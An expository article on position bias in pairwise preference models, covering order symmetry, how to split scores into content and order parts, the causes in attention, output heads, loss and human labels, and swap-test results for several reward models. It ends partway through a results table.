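# Position bias and order symmetry in pairwise preference models

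## What a joint preference model computes and what order symmetry requires

A preference model is a neural network that predicts which of two responses to the same prompt a person would prefer. Developers of language models use preference models instead of human judges because training requires too many comparisons to pay people for. Many preference models take one response at a time, but joint pairwise preference models take the prompt and both responses as a single input and output the probability that the first response is better.

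A joint model should reach the same judgement whichever response comes first. If it gives A a 70% chance of beating B when A comes first, it should give B a 30% chance of beating A when B comes first. This rule is called order symmetry (or antisymmetry in mathematics), and trained models often break it. A model that favours a response because of its position has a position bias.

### Preference pairs and scalar reward models

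Both kinds of network learn from preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the response a human annotator preferred. Annotators compare responses rather than grade them because people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Workflow*). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure in which a language model (the policy) learns to produce responses that a preference model rates highly.

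A scalar reward model reads one response at a time, together with its prompt, and gives it a single score. Dong and colleagues made theirs from Llama-3-8B, an open-weight chat model, by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

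If A scores 1 point higher than B, A has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over the pairs, which pushes the winners' scores above the losers'.

This design guarantees order symmetry. The score r(A) doesn't depend on A's position in the pair, so exchanging A and B only changes the sign of the difference r(A) − r(B). Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the two probabilities sum to 1 whatever the network's weights are, even before training. However, a scalar model ranks all responses on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

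### The joint model in its two usual forms

The older form puts a classifier on top of the concatenated text. The ranker in *LLM-BLENDER* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) joins the prompt and two candidate responses into one sequence, with special markers between them, and a transformer attends across the whole sequence. A small network then turns the markers' internal representations into one score per candidate, and the difference between the scores measures the model's confidence that the first candidate is better. Bradley-Terry also uses a difference of scores, but here each score depends on both texts and their order. Swapping the candidates therefore produces two new scores, and nothing in the design makes their difference change sign. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the two orders might give inconsistent results.

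In the newer form a language model answers a multiple-choice question. Dong and colleagues write the prompt, then a response with the label A, then a response with the label B, and train the model to produce the letter of the better one. At inference they read off the probability p_A that the next token is the letter A and the probability p_B that it is B, and take

P(first response is better) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

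The division discards any probability assigned to other tokens. The letters label positions, so a response labeled A before a swap is labeled B after it.

One reason to accept the extra complication of a joint model is that it can compare details directly. Jiang and colleagues argue that responses from strong models may differ by only a few words, and that even people find their quality hard to judge without seeing them side by side. The evidence that joint models are more accurate is mixed. Dong and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Llama-3-8B on the same data and evaluated them on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The joint model scored higher on reasoning (94.7% against 86.4%) but slightly lower on ordinary chat (98.3% against 99.4%). The two models also differed in output format and learning rate, so joint reading may not explain the whole gap. Kirin (2026), in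 *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, ran a more closely controlled comparison on a much smaller scale, using two networks that read the hidden states of a frozen language model. The network that saw both replies together picked the human favourite in 65.6% of pairs, and the one that scored each reply separately did so in 64.9%, a difference of 0.7 points with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.4.

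Joint models also need not assume that responses form a ranking. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a population's preferences can form a cycle even when each person ranks the options consistently. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A joint model can represent such a cycle, but it needs more computation. Ranking ten responses takes ten passes through a scalar model and 45 through a joint one, or 90 if every pair is run in both orders.

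Munos and colleagues assume that the preference model is order-symmetric. Their method has two policies compete in a zero-sum game, and the game is zero-sum only if this assumption holds. A trained joint network is not guaranteed to satisfy the assumption. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the output of such networks as "still highly asymmetric" even when training shuffles the responses.

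### The content part and the order part

To see how far a model departs from the rule, it helps to leave probabilities for log-odds. Write s(A,B) for the score, the log-odds that A beats B when A comes first:

s(A,B) = log [ P / (1 − P) ], where P is the model's probability for the first response

For the multiple-choice form, the score s(A,B) is log(p_A / p_B). A positive score means that the first response wins, and order symmetry requires s(B,A) = −s(A,B). As Zhang and colleagues point out, a response compared with itself must then score zero.

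Suppose a hypothetical model gives s(A,B) = 1.5 and s(B,A) = 0.5. It assigns a probability of 0.818 to A being better when A comes first, and 0.622 to B being better when B comes first. These probabilities should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.44. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, call this a violation of commutativity. The model picks whichever response comes first, but it assigns that response a higher probability when it is A, so the scores still hold some information about the responses.

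Half the difference and half the sum of the two scores separate these effects:

c = ½ [s(A,B) − s(B,A)] = 0.5

o = ½ [s(A,B) + s(B,A)] = 1.0

Kirin calls c the content part and o the order part. The two scores are then s(A,B) = o + c and s(B,A) = o − c. The sign of c flips when the responses swap because c is tied to the responses, while o stays the same because it is tied to the position. In the example, A's content multiplies its odds by about 1.6 (e to the power 0.5), and being first multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7.

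The split is complete because a pair has only two orders. With more options, a single reversal no longer isolates the whole position effect. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) works this out for multiple-choice tests with four answers. Combining an ordering with its reversal cancels a preference for earlier or later positions, but not a preference for the outer positions over the inner ones.

A pair flips when swapping the order changes the winner, which means the same place wins both times. This happens when o + c and o − c have the same sign, that is, when their product, o² − c², is positive. A pair therefore flips exactly when |o| exceeds |c|, and the sign of o determines which place wins. If |o| and |c| are equal, one of the scores is zero and the model has a tie. The invented pair flips because 1.0 exceeds 0.5.

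A pair can also break order symmetry without flipping. If the order part stays at 1.0 and the content part rises to 3.0, A wins in both orders, but the two probabilities, 0.982 and 0.119, still sum to 1.10 instead of 1. By the same arithmetic, flips should be more common among close pairs, where c is small. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six language models prompted to act as judges on two collections of texts that people had already rated, and reports that the inconsistent verdicts fell mostly on texts of similar rank. The order part may also be larger on such pairs, but checking this requires the scores as well as the verdicts.

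### Constant offsets, varying order effects and noise

Each pair has its own order part, o, and the mean of o over a dataset is the order offset. If o is 1.0 on every pair, choosing the first response only when the score exceeds 1.0 corrects every verdict. The invented model would then choose A in both orders, because its score is 1.5 when A comes first, which is above the new threshold, and 0.5 when B comes first, which is below it. If o is instead +1.0 on half the pairs and −1.0 on the other half, the order offset is zero, but no threshold helps, and the verdict still flips with the order on every pair whose content part is smaller than 1.0 in magnitude.

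Statistical models of sport treat the order effect either as a constant or as something that varies with the players' strength. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, describes a 1977 extension of the Bradley-Terry model that adds a constant to the log-odds that the chess player with the white pieces wins. He suspects that stronger players exploit the first move better, so he lets the advantage vary with the average strength of the two opponents. In his data on 11,802 master games that ended in a win, white's advantage rose only slightly, if at all, among the strongest players. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the constant version to language models as judges, with one offset for each judge.

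Cai and colleagues prove that a constant offset can be recovered even when no pair appears in both orders, provided the comparisons close a suitable loop. Three responses are enough. If the content part is a difference of two scalar scores and b is the constant offset, then s(A,B) + s(B,C) + s(C,A) = 3b, because the scalar scores cancel. This argument assumes that the responses fit a ranking. A joint model that had learned a true cycle would show a nonzero sum even without position bias. A swap test, which scores each pair in both orders and compares the results, does not require this assumption.

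Leaving the position offset out of an analysis can also make a judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is. In a constructed case in *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking AI systems from judges' verdicts, a judge with a true sensitivity of 1 appeared to have a sensitivity of 0.528 until the fitted model included a position term. On real verdicts from the MT-Bench benchmark, the fitted model ranked claude-v1 first without the position term but GPT-4 first with it, as human voters had.

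Sampling noise is distinct from position bias and is most serious for generative reward models, which state a preference as text, often after written reasoning. Two runs on an identical input can produce different reasoning and different winners. If such a model has no position bias and picks A in 80% of runs in either order, a single swap test will still produce two different winners 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) therefore first repeat each query in the same order and measure how often the most frequent answer recurs. They attribute changes of verdict to position only when this measure, which they call repetition stability, is high.

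The problem nearly disappears for models that read out a probability in one pass. When Kirin ran the same evaluator twice, 311 of 8,552 pairs still changed sign, most of them with scores close to zero. Kirin suspects the cause is numerical rounding but did not test for it.

### Measures of order bias

The flip rate is the share of pairs that flip. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on a model that judges the look of videos, computes it as the share of pairs on which the score keeps its sign after a swap. The rate depends on the set of pairs as well as the model, as expected from the condition |o| > |c|. UniRM, a general pairwise reward model in the same comparison, flipped on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another.

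Front accuracy is accuracy when the truly preferred response comes first, and back accuracy is accuracy when it comes second. Front accuracy minus back accuracy equals the share of pairs on which the model picks the first response in both orders minus the share on which it picks the second response in both orders. The sign of this difference gives the direction of the bias, and its size can never exceed the flip rate. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) found a gap of 29.4 points in favour of second place for SpeechJudge, a model that compares audio clips.

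Some studies report a similar but weaker measure. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares accuracy in a benchmark's original order with accuracy after reversing every pair. If the benchmark places the better response first half the time, a model that always picks the first response scores 50% both ways, so the gap is zero. A large gap is still useful because it gives a minimum for how many verdicts changed. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the reward model RRM-7B scored 75.8 or 29.6 on the same test depending on the order, so its verdict must have changed on at least 46% of the pairs.

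A stricter measure counts a comparison as correct only if the model picks the right response in both orders. *ConsistRM* (2026) scores generative reward models this way. Under this measure, random guessing, done independently in each order, scores 25% on average instead of 50%, and a model that always picks the first response scores 0%. Order-independent accuracy is more lenient and requires only that the content part favour the right response.

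One evaluator from Kirin, a small network that compares the hidden states of two replies, shows how far these numbers can diverge. The test set has 8,552 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with human preferences. In the table, c and o are the two parts of the score when the reply that humans preferred comes first.

| Measure | What it counts | Kirin's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
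| Front accuracy | c + o > 0 | 94.9% |
| Back accuracy | c − o > 0 | 19.2% |
| Mean of front and back accuracy | average of the two | 57.1% |
| Right in both orders | c > \|o\| | about 19% |
| Flip rate | \|o\| > \|c\| | about 76% |
| Order-independent accuracy | c > 0 | 64.7% |
| Order offset | mean of o | +1.26 |

The figures for both orders and for flips follow by subtraction from the 75.8% of pairs on which the first reply won twice. Anyone who saw only the top row would think the evaluator was excellent, and the first version of Kirin's paper did report about 95%. That version also included a check for order, and reported the correlation of −0.94 between the scores before and after a swap as a sign of good behaviour. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. If o were exactly 1.0 on every pair, the correlation would be −1 however many pairs flipped.

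Front accuracy was also misleading during training. Between the second and fifth passes over the training data, order-independent accuracy rose slightly, from 64.7% to 65.3%, and the order offset shrank from +1.26 to −0.12. Front accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% over the same passes, which looked like a collapse.

A low flip rate can be just as misleading. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell correct mathematical proofs from faulty ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B chose the same proof in both orders on 98.4% of pairs, but its accuracy was 0% because it chose the faulty proof each time. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B behaved much like Kirin's evaluator, with 94.9% front accuracy and 9.8% back accuracy.

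## Why order matters to the network, the loss and the labels

A joint model can get an order part from its attention layers, its output head, the arrangement of its training pairs, or the people who labeled them. These causes can add up or cancel out, so measuring an order offset in a trained model isn't enough to identify its source. Some of the causes can be derived mathematically, but for others the best evidence is a few controlled experiments, mostly on networks that do a different task.

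### How attention treats the two responses differently

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. Most operations in a layer work on one token at a time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) that the feed-forward networks, the layer normalisation and the projections that produce queries, keys and values give the same result wherever a token stands. Within a layer, position can therefore affect the result only through attention, the only operation that moves information between tokens.

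For each token, attention compares the token's query vector with the key vectors of other tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to average the other tokens' value vectors. Most language models apply a causal mask, which limits the average to the token itself and the tokens before it. Suppose the input consists of the prompt, response A, response B and a short closing instruction:

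1. The prompt's tokens attend only to the prompt, so their vectors are the same in both orders.
2. A's tokens attend to the prompt and to A. Their vectors would be the same if B did not exist.
3. B's tokens attend to the prompt, to A and to B, so their vectors can already contain a comparison with A.
4. The last token of the instruction attends to everything, and the output head turns its vector into the score.

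After a swap puts B first, B's vectors contain nothing about A, while A's vectors can contain a comparison with B. The last token therefore receives different vectors, not just the same ones in a new order. The architecture doesn't force the two scores to be opposites, so to satisfy order symmetry, the network has to learn two different computations that give consistent results.

Position encodings are the other source of asymmetry. The most common kind, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The closing instruction comes right after the second response, so the first response is further from it by the length of the second. Removing the causal mask would not change these distances. Wang and colleagues' remedy, PINE, which a later section describes,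 therefore changes both the mask and the positions, and their proof depends on both.

### Which place the architecture favours

None of this establishes which response gains. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the causal mask and RoPE by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They moved that document around and compared normal inference with a version in which the documents could not attend to each other but RoPE stayed in place. The causal mask generally favoured content far from the end of the input, while RoPE generally favoured content near the end.

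Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. They multiply the attention weights across layers to find how much each input token contributes to a later one. They prove that in a network made only of causal attention, this contribution converges on the first token as the number of layers grows. Early tokens influence later ones both directly and through the tokens in between, and each extra layer adds more of these indirect paths.

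Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives an exact formula for the case in which every token attends equally to itself and everything before it, which is roughly what an untrained network does. If x is a position in a long text, running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence on the last token after H layers has the density

(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

Integrating this over the first half of the text gives 50% of the total influence with one layer, 85% with two and 97% with three.

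Residual connections keep real models from collapsing onto the first token. They add each layer's input to its output, so a token can keep much of its own vector. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) model these connections and estimate their strength separately for each layer. In their analysis, the causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens, while residual connections and encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards late ones. The result is often a U shape, with the least influence in the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. Chowdhury found the U shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, with or without RoPE, and again in the pretrained version. Some dependence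 on position is therefore present before preference training begins.

The balance between these effects depends on the position encoding and the number of layers. For an encoding that subtracts m from the attention score for each token of distance, Wu and colleagues find that influence peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back, where t is the number of layers. With m = 0.1, the peak is about 114 tokens back for 12 layers and 228 for 24. If each response is 200 tokens long, doubling the depth from 12 to 24 layers moves the peak from the second response to the first.

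It is tempting to conclude that a model prefers whichever response has more influence, but influence and preference are different things. A response that strongly affects the output may lower its own score. Suppose a network computes s(A,B) = w₁q(A) − w₂q(B), where q is quality measured from an average of zero, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights it gives to the first and second place. Then

c = ½(w₁ + w₂)(q(A) − q(B))

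o = ½(w₁ − w₂)(q(A) + q(B))

If w₁ is larger, the response in first place has an advantage when both responses are good and a disadvantage when both are bad. These two effects can cancel in the order offset. The extremes of the U shape also matter less, because the first token usually belongs to the prompt or its template and the last to the closing instruction, and both stay in place when the responses swap.

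Trained models differ in the direction of their position bias, and causal models do not always favour the response that comes first. Kirin's evaluator preferred the first reply, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that three causal language models prompted to judge summaries preferred the second. Its fitted position term, which is negative when the second place has the advantage, was −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second place in both orders on 794 pairs and the first place in both orders on one.

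An experiment by Wu and colleagues on small attention-only networks comes closest to a swap test of architecture alone. Each input had eight items, each followed by its label, and then a query item. The network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. In training, the match was equally likely to be at any of the eight places. For the test, the researchers put the same item at two places, counted the label at one of them as correct, and then swapped the places. Deeper networks favoured the earlier place more strongly whichever encoding they used, though encodings that favour nearby tokens reduced this bias. Because the two items were identical, the content part was zero and even a tiny order part could decide the answer. The experiment therefore shows that an order part can survive balanced training, but it does not measure how large that part would be relative to the content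 part of an ordinary preference pair.

### Answer tokens and output heads

A joint model that answers with a letter also inherits any preference the pretrained model has between the letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested llama-30B on 1,000 four-option questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every correct answer in the MMLU benchmark to A raised the model's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

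The letter A always comes first in these questions, so the preference could be for the letter or for the position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters across the options and, separately, by removing them. They measured bias as the standard deviation, across letters, of the share of correct answers the model found. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU this was 5.5 points with normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, which suggests that most of the bias came from the letters. But Llama-30B and falcon-40B kept a pronounced bias without letters, and in two Llama-2 models the bias grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks, perhaps because the two preferences had been cancelling each other out. These are old models answering exam questions, so the results are weak evidence about current preference models, but the distinction between letter and position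 applies to any model with this format.

Zheng and colleagues describe the model's output as a prior over letters multiplied by a belief about the options. With two responses, and with π₁ and π₂ as the prior probabilities of the first and second letter, the score becomes

s(A,B) = log(π₁/π₂) + log(belief in A / belief in B)

Swapping the options reverses the second term. It leaves the first unchanged, because Zheng and colleagues assume that the prior does not depend on how the options are arranged. The first term is therefore the order part. A prior of 60% to 40% gives an order part of 0.41.

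A model's preference for the word "yes" or "no" can also look like position bias. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, train a model to say whether one response is better than the other, and report that starting from pretrained weights often brings significant position bias. If the template always asks whether the first response is better, a model that leans towards "yes" will favour the first response. Swapping the responses cannot distinguish this from a preference for the first position, but leaving them in place and asking whether the second is better would.

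Generative reward models may behave differently because they write out their answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that earlier work on letter bias measured only the first token's probability, and argues that instruction-tuned models' choices are more robust when researchers read them from the written answer.

A model can also break order symmetry without any answer tokens, and even when it encodes the two responses separately, so that neither can attend to the other. Let u and v be the vectors for A and B, and let a linear output head compute s(A,B) = w₁·u + w₂·v + b. Adding the score for the other order and halving gives

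o = ½(w₁ + w₂)·(u + v) + b

This is zero for every pair only if w₂ = −w₁ and b = 0, and ordinary training enforces neither condition. Subtracting the vectors first helps but is not enough. If the head applies a function g to u − v, order symmetry requires g to be odd, meaning g(−z) = −g(z). Adding a nonzero constant to an odd function breaks this property, and most small neural networks don't have it. Bradley-Terry reward models are order-symmetric because they subtract one score from the other and add no constant. Zhang and colleagues also encode responses separately but combine them with a skew-symmetric readout, which a later section explains.

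### What the loss rewards

Many preference datasets store each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. If a programmer joins them in that order, the first response wins every training pair. The loss on a pair is then log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score in the order shown. The network can reduce this loss by outputting the same large positive score for every pair, regardless of the responses. A constant score of 5 gives a loss of 0.0067, a score of 10 gives 0.00005, and the loss approaches zero as the constant grows. Such a model has a front accuracy of 100% and a back accuracy of 0%.

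The loss cannot prevent this because it depends only on c + o, so raising the order part, o, lowers it just as much as raising the content part, c. Raising o is probably also easier, because every pair pushes a constant in the same direction, whereas the features that make a response good vary from prompt to prompt.

A milder imbalance has a milder effect. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability η, and the winner comes first in a fraction q of the training pairs, regardless of content. Among the cases where A comes before B, A wins in proportion to ηq and B wins in proportion to (1 − η)(1 − q). The score that minimises the expected loss is the logarithm of their ratio:

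s(A,B) = log(η/(1 − η)) + log(q/(1 − q))

The first term is the content part and the second is the order part. The order part is 0.41 if the winner comes first in 60% of pairs, 2.20 at 90%, and infinite at 100%. It is zero at 50%, so with balanced orders the best possible model is exactly order-symmetric.

This result assumes unlimited data, a network that can give any score to any input, and training that reaches the minimum loss, none of which holds in practice.

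With random ordering, the network sees each pair in only one order, so the training loss constrains s(A,B) but does not directly constrain s(B,A). The model has to learn symmetry by generalising across pairs. Random ordering also leaves small imbalances by chance. Among n pairs, log(q/(1 − q)) typically differs from zero by about 2/√n, which is only 0.02 for 10,000 pairs but 0.2 for a topic or format that appears in 100 of them. A model could therefore have almost no order offset overall and still favour the first position on some kinds of prompt and the second on others.

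Showing every pair in both orders constrains both scores, but the pressure towards symmetry is weak. If A is the winner, the average loss over the two orders is

½ [log(1 + e^(−(c + o))) + log(1 + e^(−(c − o)))]

For any c, this loss is lowest at o = 0, but the minimum is shallow. On an evenly matched pair, an order part of 0.5 raises the loss only from 0.693 to 0.724. Yet an order part of that size makes the verdict depend on order for every pair whose content part is smaller than 0.5 in magnitude. The gradient on o also weakens as o shrinks, so a model that starts with a preference for one letter and trains for only a pass or two may keep some of that preference. Such slow unlearning would be consistent with Kirin's evaluator, whose order offset nearly disappeared between the second and fifth passes.

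The remaining assumption, that the network can represent any function, may fail because of the causal mask. The mask makes the two orders reach the output head through different computations, and a finite network may not be able to make the results match exactly.

### Order effects in human labels

People show position bias as well. Market researchers had documented it in paired product tests by 1969, and in 1977 Davidson and Beaver added it to the Bradley-Terry model. Theirs is the extension that the chess study in the previous section builds on. If πᵢ and πⱼ are the strengths of two items, the probability that i wins when it comes first is

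γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ)

In log-odds, this adds the constant log γ. With γ = 1.5, the first of two equally good items wins 60% of the time.

Using one position-bias constant for all raters is crude, because raters may differ. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) model each rater as answering some questions on the merits and others according to irrelevant features, such as which item is on the left. They tested this model on 13,856 judgements by 624 crowdworkers about which of two texts was harder to read. It ranked the texts more accurately than the alternatives, and they conclude that the raters had a position bias. The evidence is indirect, since a more flexible model might do better for other reasons. They then added simulated raters who always chose the first text, up to one for every real rater, and only their model's accuracy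 stayed stable. Its advantage was less clear on comparisons of search results when half of the simulated raters favoured the left side and the other half favoured one search engine. A simpler model that only estimates each rater's reliability looked more stable in that test.

Whether a preference model learns its raters' position bias depends on how the developers order the two responses, both when they show them to a rater and when they show them to the network. Suppose raters add β to the log-odds of choosing the response they see first, and c is the log-odds they would give based on content, without this bias.

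If the network receives each pair in the order the rater saw, the best score is c + β when A comes first and −c + β when B does. The model therefore learns the raters' bias as an order offset of β, even if each response was equally likely to come first.

If the developers randomize the order for the rater and, independently, for the network, the label no longer carries information about the network's order, and the best model is order-symmetric. The raters' bias still makes the labels noisier. With c = 1 and β = 2, raters choose A 95% of the time when they see it first and 27% of the time when they see it second. The average is 61%, so the model learns a content part of 0.45 instead of 1.

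Shuffling responses before training does not remove bias caused by the order in which raters saw them. Suppose raters always saw the new system's response on the left and the old system's on the right. The new system's responses then gain β in every comparison, and the network learns to treat this advantage as quality. The resulting model may be order-symmetric and pass every swap test while overrating whatever distinguishes the new system's style. Datasets that keep only "chosen" and "rejected" labels make this hard to check because they don't record which response the rater saw first.

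### Architecture against data in a retriever experiment

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested how far training data can override architecture. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into a vector, then ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Retrievers tend to miss relevant text that isn't near the start of a document.

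Yu and colleagues divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write queries that only one part could answer. They kept a query only if three other models all clearly agreed on which part answered it. They then trained eight pretrained models on four datasets of about 41,000 examples each. The relevant text was always at the beginning in one dataset, always in the middle in another, always at the end in a third, and evenly spread across the three positions in the fourth. Some of the models had a causal mask and others did not, and they used several kinds of position encoding.

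All eight came to favor the part of the document where the relevant text had been in training. On a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, when the relevant text was near the start, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 if it had trained on beginnings and 0.415 if it had trained on ends. When the relevant text was late in the document, it scored 0.407 after training on beginnings and 0.702 after training on ends. Before this training, Qwen3-0.6B was biased toward the ends of documents. Deleting the last third of a document changed its vector by 0.102, while deleting the first third changed it by 0.014. After training on beginnings, deleting the last third changed the vector by 0.029, and deleting the first third changed it by 0.257.

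The architecture still mattered, because a network needs some way to represent position before it can learn a position bias. When Yu and colleagues removed the position embeddings from BERT, which has no causal mask, skewed data no longer gave it a preference for either end. TinyLlama-NoPE, which has a causal mask but no position encoding, still learned the bias.

Evenly spread data reduced sensitivity to position by 56–87% compared with the worst skewed dataset, but did not eliminate it. On the one position-sensitivity benchmark used for all eight models, retrieval quality was still 7–14% lower at the worst position than at the best. Skewed training could also look better on a test with the same skew. On FEVER, a standard test in which the relevant text is mostly near the start, models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491, compared with 0.357 for those trained on evenly spread data. Kirin's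 evaluator benefited in the same way when the preferred reply always came first.

The experiment supports the argument from the loss. If position predicts the label, networks of very different designs learn to use it, and balanced data removes most but not all of the effect. Applying this to joint preference models is still an inference, because the retrievers learned where to look within one document, whereas a joint model compares two complete responses and can let the second attend to the first. Retrievers also have no letter preferences. The percentages do not transfer to joint models, because a drop in retrieval quality cannot be converted into a flip rate.

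## How often trained models change their verdict after a swap

A swap test on a trained model directly measures how often its verdict changes. The best-documented case is Kirin's November 2026 correction to his own paper on reading human preferences from a language model's hidden states.

### A 95% result that became 65%

In this experiment, a frozen language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, processes each reply separately. The evaluator, a small network with 4.7 million parameters, subtracts the model's hidden states for one reply from those for the other and turns the difference into a score. Kirin trained the evaluator on 50,000 pairs in five passes, with the two replies in random order. He then tested it with the preferred reply always first and reported an accuracy of 95.2% in the first version of the paper.

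For the correction, he scored the same saved network in both orders and got 94.9% front accuracy, 19.2% back accuracy and 64.7% order-independent accuracy. Always picking the longer reply gives 52.9%, so the evaluator had learned something about the replies, but much less than the original figure suggested.

The order offset was +1.26, so coming first multiplied a reply's odds of winning by about 3.5. On average, the order part was 1.5 times as large as the content part. An offset of this size is enough to explain all the other numbers. If the order part is exactly 1.26 on every pair, and the content part follows a bell curve with an average size of 0.84 and 64.7% of its values above zero, front accuracy is 95%, back accuracy is 18%, and the first reply wins both times on 77% of pairs (the measured figure was 75.8%).

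The correlation between the scores in the two orders could not reveal this offset, since a constant doesn't affect it, but it does show how much the order part varied. If the two parts of the score are uncorrelated across pairs, the correlation equals

(Var(o) − Var(c)) / (Var(o) + Var(c))

Kirin's first check, on 100 pairs, gave −0.94, and the full test set gave −0.93. The variance of the order part, o, was therefore about 4% of the variance of c, so o barely changed from pair to pair.

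The offset also changed during training. In the table, the back accuracies for every pass except the second follow from the published averages.

| Training pass | Front accuracy | Back accuracy | Mean of the two | Order-independent accuracy | Order offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 39.8% | 61.4% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 33.6% | 61.1% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
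| 4 | 67.0% | 63.2% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 67.2% | 65.1% | 65.3% | −0.12 |

In the first version of the paper, Kirin attributed the second-pass peak in front accuracy to a learning-rate schedule that happened to stop training at the right moment. The second version corrected the headline accuracy but kept this explanation. The third version withdrew the explanation because order-independent accuracy has no peak.

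Training accuracy didn't reveal the offset either. It rose steadily from 60% to 70%, because with random ordering the offset helps on about half the examples and hurts on the other half. A random-order test on new pairs would have provided some evidence, since accuracy on those pairs fell to 57.1% at the second pass, when front accuracy was highest.

By the fourth pass, the order part averaged about zero, but it still varied between pairs. Otherwise, front accuracy could not have been 3.8 points above back accuracy while the offset was slightly negative. The gap also means that at least 3.8% of pairs still flipped.

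The evaluator works only on the difference between the two replies, so the order part must come from a function that isn't odd, for example one with a constant added in a late layer. Causal attention between the replies and a preference for a letter cannot be responsible, because the evaluator has neither. Why the constant grew so large under random ordering and then vanished remains unexplained. Kirin found almost the same curve when he ran the evaluator's five saved versions on a second variant of Ouro, but he trained the evaluator only once, on one dataset.

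### Reward models that write out a verdict

Larger models also change their verdicts. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests five generative reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for position bias. Each model judged the pairs in six benchmarks three times: once in a fixed order, once with every pair reversed, and once with each pair in random order. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the fixed and reversed orders, in percentage points.

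| Model | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 8.2 | 46.2 | 22.0 |
| RM-R1-7B, built on DeepSeek's distilled model | 1.9 | 9.9 | 5.7 |
| RM-R1-7B, built on Qwen-2.5 | 0.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Rubric-RM | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Rubric-ARM | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

RRM-7B's gap of 46.2 points was on the instruction-following benchmark PPE-IFEval. It had a similar gap on IFBench, with 74.2% in one order and 30.2% in the other. The two RM-R1 models both had their largest gap on InfoBench. Rubric-ARM, whose developers shuffled the responses during training, had the smallest average gap.

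The third run, which used a random order, shows how much of this could be chance. Its accuracy should fall about halfway between those of the two fixed orders. For the DeepSeek version of RM-R1 on FollowBench, the fixed orders gave 79.0% and 70.6%, so the random order should have given about 74.8%, but it gave 69.7%, lower than either. If chance can move a result by 5 points, many of the smaller gaps in the table may not reflect position at all. The gaps of more than 40 points are far too large to be explained by chance.

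Such gaps also give only a minimum for the flip rate, so the table shows that RRM-7B depends heavily on order but not that Rubric-ARM seldom flips.

*FormalRewardBench* gives enough detail to calculate how often models changed their verdict after a swap. It has 250 pairs, each with a correct and a faulty proof of the same theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The developers made the faulty proofs in five ways, such as changing a single lemma or replacing the proof with Python code, so the labels don't depend on anyone's taste. The models judged every pair in both orders. The following table breaks down the results as percentages of pairs, calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

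| Model | Right in both orders | Right only with the correct proof first | Right only with it second | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
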